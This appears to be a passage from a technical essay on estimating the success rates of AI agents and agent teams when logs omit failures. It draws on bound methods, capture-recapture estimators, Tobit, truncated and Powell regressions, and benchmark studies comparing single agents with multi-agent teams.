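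The labeled successes may also be a biased sample, for instance if reviewers confirm the most impressive results first. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls this setting particularly challenging and says that existing methods either estimate each example's chance of being labeled or make restrictive assumptions about it.

### Bounds without a model

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that avoids such assumptions and reports every value compatible with the data. Suppose an operator knows that, of 100 attempts, 12 succeeded and 70 failed, but the outcomes of the other 18 were lost. The success rate is 12% if all 18 failed and 30% if all 18 succeeded. The difference between these bounds equals the share of outcomes lost.

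In a success-only log, the number of failures is unknown and could be any whole number from 0 upward. The bounds on the success rate are therefore 0 and 1, with 0 itself excluded because the log contains at least one success.

Facts from outside the log can narrow the range of possible success rates. If the operator's computers could not have started the group more than 400 times in the period, 12 successes imply a rate of at least 3%. Together with the mix of short and long tasks, that would put the rate between 3% and 67%. The upper figure would be uncertain because it would rest on only 12 successes, nine on short tasks and three on long ones. The interval is wide, but it doesn't depend on assuming a normal distribution or a logistic curve.

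### Estimating the number of unsolved tasks

When a log names the task solved in each success, repeated successes can help estimate how many tasks went unsolved. Ecologists use the same approach to estimate animal populations. They trap animals on several occasions, mark the ones they catch, and use the number of recaptures to estimate how many they never caught. In a series of attempts on a list of open mathematical problems, for example, an unsolved problem corresponds to an animal that was never caught.

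Suppose an operator knows that a group attempted each task four times but has lost the list of tasks. The log contains 65 tasks, of which the group solved 28 once, 18 twice, 12 three times and 7 all four times. That makes 128 successes in 260 attempts, a success rate of 49% on the logged tasks. The overall rate is lower if the group failed all four attempts at any other tasks.

These counts are zero-truncated, meaning that every zero is missing. If all tasks had the same success probability q, the average count among the named tasks would be 4q/(1 − (1 − q)⁴). Setting this equal to the observed average, 128/65, gives q = 45% and about 7 unsolved tasks. But if the tasks were equally difficult, the log should contain about 22, 26, 14 and 3 tasks with one, two, three and four successes. The actual log has more tasks with one success and more with four, which suggests that some tasks are much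 harder than others.

The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for the number of unsolved tasks that allows for such differences. For a task with success probability q, the probabilities of zero, one and two successes in four attempts are (1 − q)⁴, 4q(1 − q)³ and 6q²(1 − q)². Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the expected numbers of tasks with these counts. If all tasks are alike, (f₁/4)² equals f₀ × f₂/6. If they differ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that (f₁/4)² is smaller than the product. In either case,

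f₀ ≥ (f₁/4)² / (f₂/6) = 7² / 3 ≈ 16.

With at least 16 unsolved tasks, the group made at least 325 attempts, and its success rate was at most 39%. The counts in a real log vary by chance, so this limit would need a margin of error. When each task gets many attempts, the lower bound on the number of unsolved tasks is approximately f₁²/(2f₂).

The bound applies only if the group keeps attempting tasks it has already solved. If the operator stops work on each task after its first success, each solved task appears in the log exactly once, so f₂ is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. Estimating the success rate also requires the number of attempts per task, which is hard to infer from the counts.

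Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the number of unsolved tasks but no upper bound. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that even very large samples may not determine the size of a population, because reasonable descriptions of the differences between animals can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes. The counts in the example come from Link's reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006). Applied to tasks, one explanation of these counts is that three quarters of the tasks have a success probability of 25% and the rest have 75%. Another is that the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2, in which nearly hopeless tasks are the most common. Both predict counts in the exact ratio 28 :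 18 : 12 : 7.

| Assumption about the tasks | Unsolved tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 7 | 45% |
| Any differences (Chao's bound) | at least 16 | at most 39% |
| Two levels of difficulty, 25% and 75% | 20 | 37.5% |
| Beta distribution | 63 | 25% |
| Beta distribution, plus 872 impossible tasks | 935 | 3.2% |

The counts are some evidence against the top row of the table, but they can't be used to choose among the three explanations at the bottom, however many tasks the log contains.

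The last row is the simplest case. Tasks that the group can never solve don't appear in the log, no matter how many there are. Link (2004) reports in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* that ecologists usually dismiss the corresponding problem by saying that they estimate only the observable part of the population. Restricting the estimate to solvable tasks would likewise be reasonable for someone who wants the success rate on those tasks, but it is of little use to an operator who wants to know how often the group will succeed on future tasks, because the operator can't tell in advance which ones are solvable.

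Excluding impossible tasks does not remove the ambiguity. In another example by Link, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six occasions. Two distributions still predict identical data, but one implies 22 uncaught animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 15. In a further example with five occasions, a beta distribution and a logit-normal distribution (in which the log-odds are normally distributed) predict counts that agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the beta implies 156 uncaught animals for every 100 caught and the logit-normal implies 83.

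Holzmann and colleagues proved that the population size is identified if the analyst knows the correct family of distributions. Three occasions are enough for the beta family, and four for a mixture of two levels. Link accepted the proofs but replied that analysts generally choose the family for convenience and cannot test that choice with the data. The example of the 65 tasks supports Link, because each of the two competing explanations belongs to a family that is identified with four attempts.

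Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue, contrary to Link, that the complete likelihood overcomes the problem. Link considers only how the counts are distributed among the animals caught. The complete likelihood also includes the probability of catching that many animals from a population of a given size. In the example, this extra factor adds little. One explanation implies about 85 tasks with a 76% chance of appearing in the log, and the other implies 128 tasks with a 51% chance, so both predict 65 named tasks. The extra factor favors the smaller total by about 1.4 to 1, and this ratio would be the same in a log a thousand times as long, whichever explanation was true.

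How much this matters for agents depends on how much tasks differ, and there is evidence that they differ greatly. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, has published results of repeated runs on the same tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of these results, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. Either the tasks differ in difficulty by more than the prediction allowed for, or runs on the same task are not independent, which would violate another assumption of these methods.

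### What repeated runs add

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which cites that analysis, examines what repeated runs can identify that single runs cannot. Its data are complete, and each run is a separate attempt by one agent. It starts from the curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time a human needs for the task. If the curve falls slowly for long tasks, one possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the agent succeeds mostly on the easy ones.

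In Zhao's model, a task that takes a human time t has success probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ), where Z is the task's unobserved difficulty and s is a constant. The risk of failure falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Suppose the measured curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^0.8), where h is the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time. Zhao proves that every k of 0.8 or more can produce this curve, given a suitable distribution of Z, so even an unlimited number of tasks with one run each could not show whether the risk falls or rises.

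Two runs per task can distinguish between values of k, because the probability that both succeed, S(2^(1/k) × t), depends on k. For tasks of length h, a single run succeeds 50% of the time whatever the value of k, but both runs succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. This assumes that runs on the same task are independent and have the same probability of success. If a shared fault made both runs fail, the analyst would mistake it for a difference in difficulty between tasks.

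Interpreting k as a change in risk during a task also assumes that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task of that length. Zhao tested this assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open models. Each time, asking for twice as many steps reduced average accuracy on the steps common to both versions, so the assumption failed for those tasks.

Part of this information survives when the failures are missing. Suppose an agent makes two runs on every task, and the log shows 20 tasks that it solved twice and 20 that it solved once. That makes 60 successes, 40 of which are on tasks where the other run also succeeded. The chance that one run succeeds, given that the other run on the task did, is about 40/60 = 67%. An operator can therefore estimate how repeatable the successes are without assuming anything about the distribution of difficulty. The operator can't estimate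 the overall success rate, however, because the log would look the same for 60 tasks with an overall rate of 50% and for 600 tasks with an overall rate of 5%.

Zhao's model could in principle estimate the missing level from how this 67% changes with task length, but only because it assumes that the success rate approaches 100% as tasks become very short. This is again the assumption of a certain success. If a fixed share of tasks at every length were impossible, repeatability would be unchanged, but the true success rate would be lower than the model's estimate.

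### Records of which action won

Some systems record which of several options did best but not whether any of them worked. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies such records for agents that have failed partway through a task and can recover in several ways, such as retrying the step or handing over to another agent. An orchestrator that stores only which subagent's answer it preferred would produce a similar record.

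In one example, two actions of equal cost are each tried once per round, and their outcomes are independent. After each round, the record shows which action has more successes so far, or that they are tied. If the success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, action 1 alone succeeds in the first round with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, action 2 alone succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and they tie with probability 0.74. If the success probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the corresponding figures are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and again 0.74. Most ties are double successes in the first case and double failures in the second.

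Xu and colleagues prove that the two cases remain indistinguishable after any number of rounds. They swap the two actions and exchange success with failure, so that a success of either action becomes a failure of the other. This leaves the difference between the actions' success totals unchanged in every round. The probabilities (p₁, p₂) and (1 − p₂, 1 − p₁) therefore produce the same distribution of winners.

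This record is more informative than a success-only log in one respect, because it includes rounds in which everything failed. It narrows the possibilities to two pairs of probabilities, and the average success rate of the two actions, 85% or 15% in the example, is enough to choose between them. The result covers two independent actions of equal cost, but the paper's experiments also show the confusion between shared success and shared failure. Xu and colleagues ran three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from 12 points at which an agent had failed. They tried each of three recovery actions eight times per model at each point, for 864 runs in all. With one trial per action, separate trials of the Luna model agreed on the best action or set of tied actions 85.4% of the time. The selected actions succeeded in 1.4% of later trials, and in every case of agreement, all the actions had failed.

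## How far the estimates move when the assumptions are wrong

If scores are not normally distributed, or if their variance differs between attempts, both Tobit and truncated regression can converge on wrong values as the data grow. Small errors may be tolerable, since an estimate of 13% would still be useful if the true success rate were 12%. Around 1980, several economists calculated how large the errors would be. They chose a true distribution that broke one assumption, worked out what each method would estimate from unlimited data, and compared the result with the truth. The difference is called the asymptotic bias. Most of these calculations use a model without characteristics, so the only unknowns are the latent mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The threshold is 0 throughout.

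### Unequal variances

Hurd (1979), in *Estimation in truncated samples when there is heteroscedasticity*, studied a mixture of two equally common kinds of observation with the same latent mean but different standard deviations. He applied the truncated model to it, which assumes a single standard deviation. The bias was large even for differences in variance that he considered normal in empirical work. It grew with the difference in variance and with the share of cases missing, and he found no general rule for its direction. He expected similar results for censored data.

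Arabmazar and Schmidt (1981, 1982) found that wrong assumptions affect estimates from censored and truncated data very differently. Suppose the latent mean is 0 for all attempts, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for half of them and 1 for the other half, so that 50% of attempts succeed. Truncated regression, which uses only the successes, estimates a mean of −1.47 and a standard deviation of 1.23, which imply a success rate of about 12%. Tobit, which also counts the failures, estimates −0.02 and 0.80, which imply about 49%. An operator with a success-only log would therefore estimate about seven failures per success, when the actual ratio is one to one.

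In a harder case, the latent mean is −1, the standard deviations are 1 and 2, and 23% of attempts succeed. Tobit estimates the latent mean with a bias of −0.31. For truncated regression, Arabmazar reported a bias of −11.74, after failing to reproduce a figure in Hurd's table that implies −33.30. Either truncated regression bias would put the estimated success rate well below 1%.

Arabmazar and Schmidt conjectured that variances differing by a factor of two do little harm to Tobit estimates unless more than half the cases lie at the limit. They could only conjecture this because their model had no explanatory variables. A group that succeeds in 12% of its attempts has 88% of them at the limit, so its estimated latent mean could be unreliable even if the operator had counted every failure.

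Arabmazar also derived a test for unequal variances that works on truncated as well as censored data. It tests whether the squared residuals, adjusted for the missing cases, vary with recorded characteristics. An operator could use it to check, for example, whether the variance of scores changes with team size. It would not reliably detect differences in variance that stem from something the log omits.

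### Why the count of failures steadies the estimate

Arabmazar's suggested explanation is that a mistake in the model's probability of failure enters every factor of the truncated likelihood, but only the factors for failures in the Tobit likelihood.

In the first example, the logged margins have a mean of 0.60, and the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean is 0.86. A single normal distribution with a 50% success rate would give a ratio of 0.76. The ratio is higher here because the low-variance attempts produce many margins near zero, while the high-variance attempts produce the large ones. A single normal distribution gives a ratio of 0.86 only when about 12% of attempts succeed. Truncated regression therefore attributes the extra spread to missing failures, when it comes from mixing two kinds of attempt.

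If the operator also knows that 50 of 100 attempts failed, that explanation no longer fits the data, because so few failures would be almost impossible at a 12% success rate. The Tobit model then has to fit the spread in another way, and its estimated standard deviation falls between the two true values.

Knowing the count keeps the estimated success rate closer to the truth than the estimated latent mean. With a true latent mean of −1 and standard deviations of 1 and 10, Tobit estimates the mean as −5.23, but the fitted model implies a success rate of 30%, close to the true 31%. Counting already gives the success rate here, so Tobit is useful mainly for other questions, such as the effect of team size.

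Arabmazar's results for estimating the difference between two types of case are fairly encouraging. He considered two equally common types whose latent means differ by 1. The errors were heavy-tailed, and the failures were counted. Tobit estimated the difference as 1.04 when the means were 1 and 0, and as 1.14 when they were 0 and −1. When the means were −3 and −4, where successes are very rare, both estimated means were off by more than 5, but the estimated difference was 1.25.

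### Heavy-tailed errors

Goldberger (1980) kept the variance constant and changed the shape of the errors. He fitted a truncated normal model to scores that followed Student, logistic or Laplace distributions, which are symmetric but produce extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. The bias was negligible when few cases were missing, larger than he had expected with moderate truncation, and substantial when less than 15% of the population remained in the sample, as would happen with a success rate of 12%.

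Goldberger also assumed that the analyst knows the standard deviation, which removes most of the difficulty. When Arabmazar and Schmidt dropped this assumption, the biases generally became much larger. They found almost no bias in samples that were 75% complete. In samples that were 50% complete, the bias was substantial for truncated data but small for censored data, and when most cases were missing, it was substantial for both. In some truncated samples, the corrected estimate was further from the true mean than the plain average of the observed scores.

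Arellano and Bover (1986), in *Estimating Contaminated Limited Dependent Variable Models*, repeated the calculation with errors drawn from two normal distributions. In their mildest case, 31% of the errors have a variance 7.5 times that of the rest. The overall variance is 1, and the tails are as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution by the usual measure, the fourth moment. The success rates implied by their results are:

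| True success rate | Bias in latent mean, Tobit | Implied success rate, Tobit | Bias in latent mean, truncated | Implied success rate, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.03 | 91% | −0.04 | 88% |
| 85% | 0.03 | 82% | −0.41 | 63% |
| 71% | 0.02 | 67% | −2.34 | 13% |
| 50% | −0.07 | 47% | no finite estimate | near 0% |
| 15% | −0.75 | 15% | no finite estimate | near 0% |

Truncated regression works well only when almost every attempt succeeds, which is when the operator needs it least. As the true success rate falls from 85% to 71%, its estimate falls from 63% to 13%. In the last two rows, the ratio of standard deviation to mean among the logged margins is above 1, so the equations have no solution by del Castillo's condition. Arellano and Bover report biases of −10.99 and −11.70 for these rows, but these values presumably reflect where the computer stopped searching.

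When successes are very rare, the error changes direction and the estimated success rate is too high. With a latent mean of −2.8, about 1.2% of attempts succeed, and nearly all the successes come from the 31% of attempts with high variance. Truncated regression recovers the mean correctly but assumes that every attempt has high variance, so its estimate of the success rate is 3.8%, about three times the true rate. An operator can't correct for these errors with a rule of thumb, because an estimated rate of 4% could be too high or far too low.

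### Simulations in which Tobit did well

Some studies found Tobit more robust than these calculations might suggest. Paarsch (1984), in *A Monte Carlo comparison of estimators for censored regression models*, generated artificial samples of 50, 100 and 200 observations with normal, Laplace and Cauchy errors. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its mean and variance do not exist. According to *Small Sample Properties of Tobit Models*, maximum likelihood that assumed normal errors beat the alternatives under both normal and Laplace errors, but did worse than an estimator based on absolute deviations under Cauchy errors. A later study by Moon gave similar results using 500 repetitions per case, compared with Paarsch's 100.

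*Small Sample Properties of Tobit Models* treats the Laplace result as a surprising conflict with Goldberger and with Arabmazar and Schmidt, but the type of data explains most of the conflict. Paarsch's samples were censored, with 25% or 50% of the observations at the limit, and in that range Arabmazar and Schmidt also found little bias. Goldberger's samples were truncated. Paarsch was also comparing estimators with one another, and a slightly biased estimator can perform best if the others are much noisier. The study therefore supports using Tobit on a log that includes failures, but it provides no evidence about truncated regression on a log that omits them.

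Skewed errors are a harder test than the symmetric ones considered so far. In simulations by Flood (1985), a corrected form of least squares did better than maximum likelihood when the errors were highly skewed. Arellano and Bover analyzed the weekly working hours of 2,539 married women in Britain, 42.5% of whom did no paid work. Allowing for heavy tails changed most Tobit coefficients by only 10% to 20%. Allowing for skewness as well reduced the estimated effect of other household income by a third and the main age coefficient by almost half, but hardly changed the effect of having preschool children. Arellano and Bover suspected that the skewness was a sign of something missing from the model.

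The most favorable recent result comes from Gomes (2026). *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* considers the cost of AI subscriptions with a usage cap, such as those for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Once a customer reaches the cap, the provider can't observe how much more they would have used. Gomes simulated 50,000 costs whose logarithms were normally distributed with mean 2.6 and standard deviation 1.3, and capped 5%, 20% or 40% of them. With 40% capped, an ordinary fit underestimated the mean by 32.1% and the standard deviation by 35.4%. A Tobit-style fit recovered both to within 1% at all three levels.

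The naive error looks larger on the original scale, where the true parameters give an average cost of about 31 units and the naive ones give about 8. An analyst would make errors of this size by discarding the capped costs and treating the rest as complete, as happens when someone reads a success-only log as a full record.

The Tobit-style fit had two advantages that a success-only log lacks: a count of the capped cases, and a fitted distribution from the same family as the true one. With the right family, truncated regression would also have done well, because about 30,000 uncapped costs are enough to estimate the capped share to within a couple of percentage points. The simulation therefore shows how much a correct model helps, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong. Gomes also points out that an outside analyst may not know where Anthropic's weekly cap lies in tokens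 or dollars, because the company expresses it in its own usage units.

### Powell's estimator: symmetry in place of normality

*Symmetrically Trimmed Least Squares Estimation for Tobit Models* (Powell, 1983) replaces the assumptions that errors are normal and have equal variance with the weaker assumption that they are symmetric. This means a score is as likely to land a given distance above its expected value as the same distance below it.

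Suppose attempts of a certain type have an expected score of 2. A success-only log omits every score below 0. Powell's estimator restores symmetry by also discarding scores above 4, which is as far above the expected score as 0 is below it. The remaining scores are symmetric around 2, so ordinary least squares finds the right center. The analyst doesn't know the expected score beforehand and has to search for a value that matches the center of the scores left after trimming around that value. More than one value may do so, and Powell chooses among them by minimizing a sum of squares. With censored data, where failures are recorded as 0, the estimator lowers scores above 4 to 4 instead of discarding them.

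Symmetry also gives an estimate of how many failures are missing, although Powell's aim was to estimate regression coefficients. In the example, attempts should score below 0 as often as above 4. If the log has 90 successes of this type and 10 of them score above 4, about 10 failures are missing, and the success rate is about 90%.

This trimming works only for attempts that are more likely than not to succeed. Suppose the success threshold is 0 and an attempt's expected score is −1. Every logged score is then at least 1 above the expected score, and the matching scores on the other side are all −2 or lower and therefore missing. Trimming can't balance the two sides, so the estimator drops every attempt whose expected score is below the threshold. If errors are symmetric, those are the attempts with less than a 50% chance of success. A group with an overall success rate of 12% might still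 have some task types above 50%, but the analyst would have to assume that the same regression weights apply to the harder tasks. If no task type is above 50%, the estimator has no attempts left to use.

Truncated data require one more assumption, that the errors have a single peak. If the errors were spread evenly over a range, many trimming points would leave a symmetric set, and we could not tell from the data which was right. With two peaks, the estimator might give the wrong center.

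Powell tested only the censored version in simulations, using samples of 200 with half the observations at the limit and a true slope of 1:

| Errors | Average slope, Tobit | Average slope, Powell's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variance | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Laplace | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Normal, variance rising with expected score | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| Normal, variance falling with expected score | 0.81 | 1.01 |

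Unequal variances distorted Tobit much more than Laplace errors did, and Powell suggested that they may be the more serious problem in censored regression. His own estimator makes weaker assumptions, but its slopes varied more than three times as much from sample to sample as Tobit's when the errors were normal with equal variance. This is partly because it discards about half the observations. A large difference between the two estimates can still be a sign that the scores violate normality or equal variance, although skewed errors would make Powell's estimate unreliable too.

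## Why the success of a group of agents does not fit the standard model

In the calculations so far, each attempt has one latent score, with a random part that is normal or at least symmetric. A group's score depends on how its members' scores combine. Two simple ways of combining them violate the model's assumptions, even if every member's score is normal.

### The highest score and the lowest score

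An orchestrator may set k agents on the same task and count the attempt as a success if any of them succeeds. If it can recognize a correct result, the group's score is the highest of the k scores. Let p be each agent's chance of success and F(y) the probability that an agent's score is at or below y. For independent agents,

P(highest score ≤ y) = F(y)ᵏ and success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An orchestrator may instead divide the task into k parts, all of which have to succeed. The group's score is then the lowest of the k scores, and its success rate is pᵏ. A group of twenty agents that each succeed 95% of the time therefore succeeds only 36% of the time. When one success is enough, a group of twenty succeeds 64% of the time even if each agent's success rate is only 5%.

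The table shows the first arrangement for agents whose scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each agent has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold of 1.645. For the lowest score, the means change sign and the standard deviations stay the same.

| Agents | Mean of the highest score | Standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 23% |
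| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 99% |

The highest of several normal scores is skewed to the right and the lowest is skewed to the left, so neither is normally distributed. The mean of the highest score rises quickly with the first few agents and slowly after that, so a regression in which each extra agent adds a fixed amount would be wrong. Using the logarithm of team size would come closer. The standard deviation falls by almost half between one agent and 20, so data from teams of different sizes have the unequal variances that make truncated regression so inaccurate.

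The problem remains even when all teams are the same size. For 20 independent agents, the standard deviation of the margins of successful attempts is about 0.78 times their mean. In the truncated normal model, that ratio corresponds to a success rate of about 41%, so with unlimited data the estimate would converge to about 41%, although the true rate is 64%.

### Agents that fail together

A group's success rate depends even more on whether its members fail on the same tasks. In every row of the next table, a single agent succeeds 5% of the time on average, and the agents' outcomes on any given task are independent.

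| How often one agent succeeds | Success rate of 20 agents |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 64% |
| 10% on half the tasks, never on the others | 44% |
| 50% on a tenth of the tasks, never on the others | 10% |
| Always on a twentieth of the tasks, never on the others | 5% |

In the last row, all 20 agents fail on the same tasks, so 19 of them add nothing. But when every part must succeed, shared failures raise the overall success rate. Twenty parts that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed 95% of the time if they fail on the same tasks, but only 36% of the time if their failures are independent.

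A log that records only that the group succeeded would look the same whether the group's success rate was 64% or 5%. The distribution of margins would differ in shape between the two cases, but an analyst could use that difference only by assuming a distribution for the agents' scores. A better clue is the number of agents that succeeded in each logged attempt, which averages 1.6 in the first row and 20 in the last. This count is lost if the orchestrator stops the other agents after the first success.

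Even a log that includes the number of winners has no information about tasks on which nobody wins. In the second row, successful attempts have 2.3 winners on average. A group whose agents each succeed 10% of the time on every task would have the same average and distribution of winners in its successful attempts, but would succeed in 88% of attempts instead of 44%.

### What repeated runs show

Researchers can test independence directly when they keep every run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests. The agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B and succeeded in 68% of its 1,200 runs. The table compares the results with two calculations. One assumes that every run has an independent 68% chance of success. The other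 assumes that latent scores are normally distributed and uses a correlation of 0.92 between runs on the same task, chosen to fit the data.

| Successes in 8 runs | Tasks observed | Independent runs | Normal scores, correlation 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77 | 7 | 79 |
| 1 or 7 | 24 | 26 | 17 |
| 2 to 6 | 21 | 117 | 26 |
| 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The eight runs are far from independent. On 122 tasks (81%), at least one run succeeded. If the runs were independent, a 68% success rate per run would raise that share to more than 99.9%. All eight succeeded on 51% of tasks, compared with the 5% expected under independence.

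Normal latent scores can produce an all-or-nothing pattern of success if most of the variation lies between tasks and little of it between runs on the same task. These data are therefore compatible with a normal latent score, but they rule out treating the runs as independent draws from it.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. In 83% of the sets of runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with 60% expected under a baseline model. That model already allows for the time a human needs for each task, so the excess must come from something else that runs on the same task share.

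One of Nguyen and Fithian's improved models gives each task a normally distributed difficulty and lets the variance of that difficulty change with task length, whereas Tobit would hold it constant. They also add a correlation between runs by the same system on the same task, because a single difficulty score per task doesn't capture how well a particular system suits the task. Agents built on the same AI model are likely to share such strengths and weaknesses when they work as a team.

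Both studies used repeated runs of agents working alone. Teams might behave differently, because their members can divide the work and correct one another. The best evidence on whole teams comes from *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), which tested solo agents and teams on ProgramBench. In each of the benchmark's 200 tasks, agents must rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they cannot see. Hidden tests give each result a graded reward of up to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rewards from two runs on the same task correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 for solo agents and 0.88 to 0.92 for teams. Some teams of the weaker Luna model were less consistent, with correlations as low as 0.66.

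With correlations this high, extra agents help much less than the formula for independent agents implies. If 20 agents each succeed 5% of the time and their normal scores have a correlation of 0.9, at least one agent succeeds in about 14% of attempts. The standard deviation of the highest score is then 0.96, close to the 1.00 for a single agent, so high correlation removes most of the problem of unequal variances. The remaining problem is the distribution of task difficulty, including the tasks that no agent solves.

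### Tasks that no run solves

There are at least two explanations for why Shen and colleagues' agent never solved 28 of the tasks. Under the normal model in the table, these tasks are the hard end of a continuous range, and the agent would solve about 11 of them at least once if it made 100 runs on each. Alternatively, all 28 could be impossible for this agent, perhaps because it always misunderstands the problem or lacks a tool. With 100 runs per task, the agent would solve about 89% of all the tasks under the first explanation but only 81% under the second.

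The share of tasks that are impossible can't be estimated from a log of successes, because impossible tasks never appear in it. If a share π of tasks is impossible and attempts on the others succeed with probability q, the overall success rate is (1 − π)q. Extrapolation from the log can at best recover q. Adding agents can raise q toward 100%, but the overall rate cannot exceed 1 − π.

Counts of repeated successes would help little in this case. Suppose the agent solved seven tasks exactly once and five exactly twice, roughly as the normal model predicts. Chao's formula would then give a lower bound of about four unsolved tasks, which is correct but far below the true number of 28.

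The complete record doesn't show whether the 28 tasks are impossible either, but it shows which tasks they are, so someone can examine them or run the agents on them more times.

### Controlled comparisons of teams and single agents

The formulas for the highest and lowest score assume that the members' abilities stay the same when they join a team. Controlled comparisons show that this is often wrong. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, decentralized teams debated, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct exchange between members.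 Tools and prompts were the same throughout. Each team was allowed roughly the same total amount of computation as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team | Centralized ÷ single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 1.81 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 1.00 |
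| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 0.99 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 0.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 0.97 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% | 0.81 |

The financial tasks are easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news. Crafting an object in PlanCraft takes a short sequence of dependent steps, and the teams used their budget on redundant subtasks and messages. The figures are averages over eight or nine models. The last two rows are the least certain, because each configuration was run on only 20 tasks and its result is therefore uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

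If every failure were deleted from these data, an analyst could still calculate the last column. Each architecture faced the same number of tasks, so the numbers of logged successes are in the same ratio as the success rates. The analyst would still find that centralized teams succeeded 1.8 times as often as single agents on the financial tasks and half as often in PlanCraft. But they could not calculate the success rates themselves without knowing how many tasks there were.

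One of the main conclusions of Kim and colleagues' study is that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of validation configurations, and describes it as a practical rule, not a universal principle. Success-only logs could not have supported this conclusion, and an operator with such a log couldn't apply the rule, because both depend on the level of the single agent's success rate.

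#### Choosing the best answer under a fixed budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested a design close to the highest-score model. Several agents answered the same question independently, and a judge picked the best answer. Together, the agents had the same budget of thinking tokens (the text a model generates while reasoning) as a single agent. With a budget of 500 tokens, the single agent was right 39% of the time on average and the team 31%, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

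The highest-score formula can't produce that result if p stays fixed, because extra agents can never lower the maximum. In the experiment, however, each agent had only part of the budget, and the judge could pick a wrong answer when a right one was available. Debating teams did better, at 38%. Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material the sender wrote it from, so an ideal single agent with all the material would do at least as well as agents that exchange messages. Real agents use long contexts imperfectly, so teams can still do better than a single agent, as they did on the financial tasks.

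The designs would rank the same even if failures were not logged, because every design faced the same questions. But the operator could not tell from the log whether the losing team lacked a right answer or had one that the judge rejected. The operator should buy better agents in the first case and a better judge in the second.

#### Losses from coordination

The lowest-score formula can fail too. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents that had to cooperate succeeded 25% of the time with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single agent with the same total workload succeeded about twice as often. The single agent also had to complete every part, so the number of parts can't explain the difference. The pairs failed to share useful information, broke their own commitments and misjudged what their partners would do. In rare cases they coordinated well. A log of successes would over-represent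 those cases, so a reader might conclude that the agents usually work well together.

Stronger members don't always make a stronger group either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible joint result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50% with the same instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Under either formula, replacing every member with a better one would raise the group's score. So an operator can't reliably calculate a group's success rate, even from complete records of its members working alone.

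#### Differences that are visible mainly in the failures

When nearly every attempt succeeds, the successes contain little evidence of improvement. *DrugCoding* (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of a programming system for drug discovery, using seven models. The average success rate was 96.79% for the single-agent version and 97.35% for the multi-agent version, which was better with four models and worse with three. The largest gain was with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 92.16% to 98.40%. Successes rose by about 7%, while failures fell almost fivefold, from 7.84% to 1.60%. A log of successes alone would show only the 7% rise, which a 7% increase in the number of attempts could also have caused.

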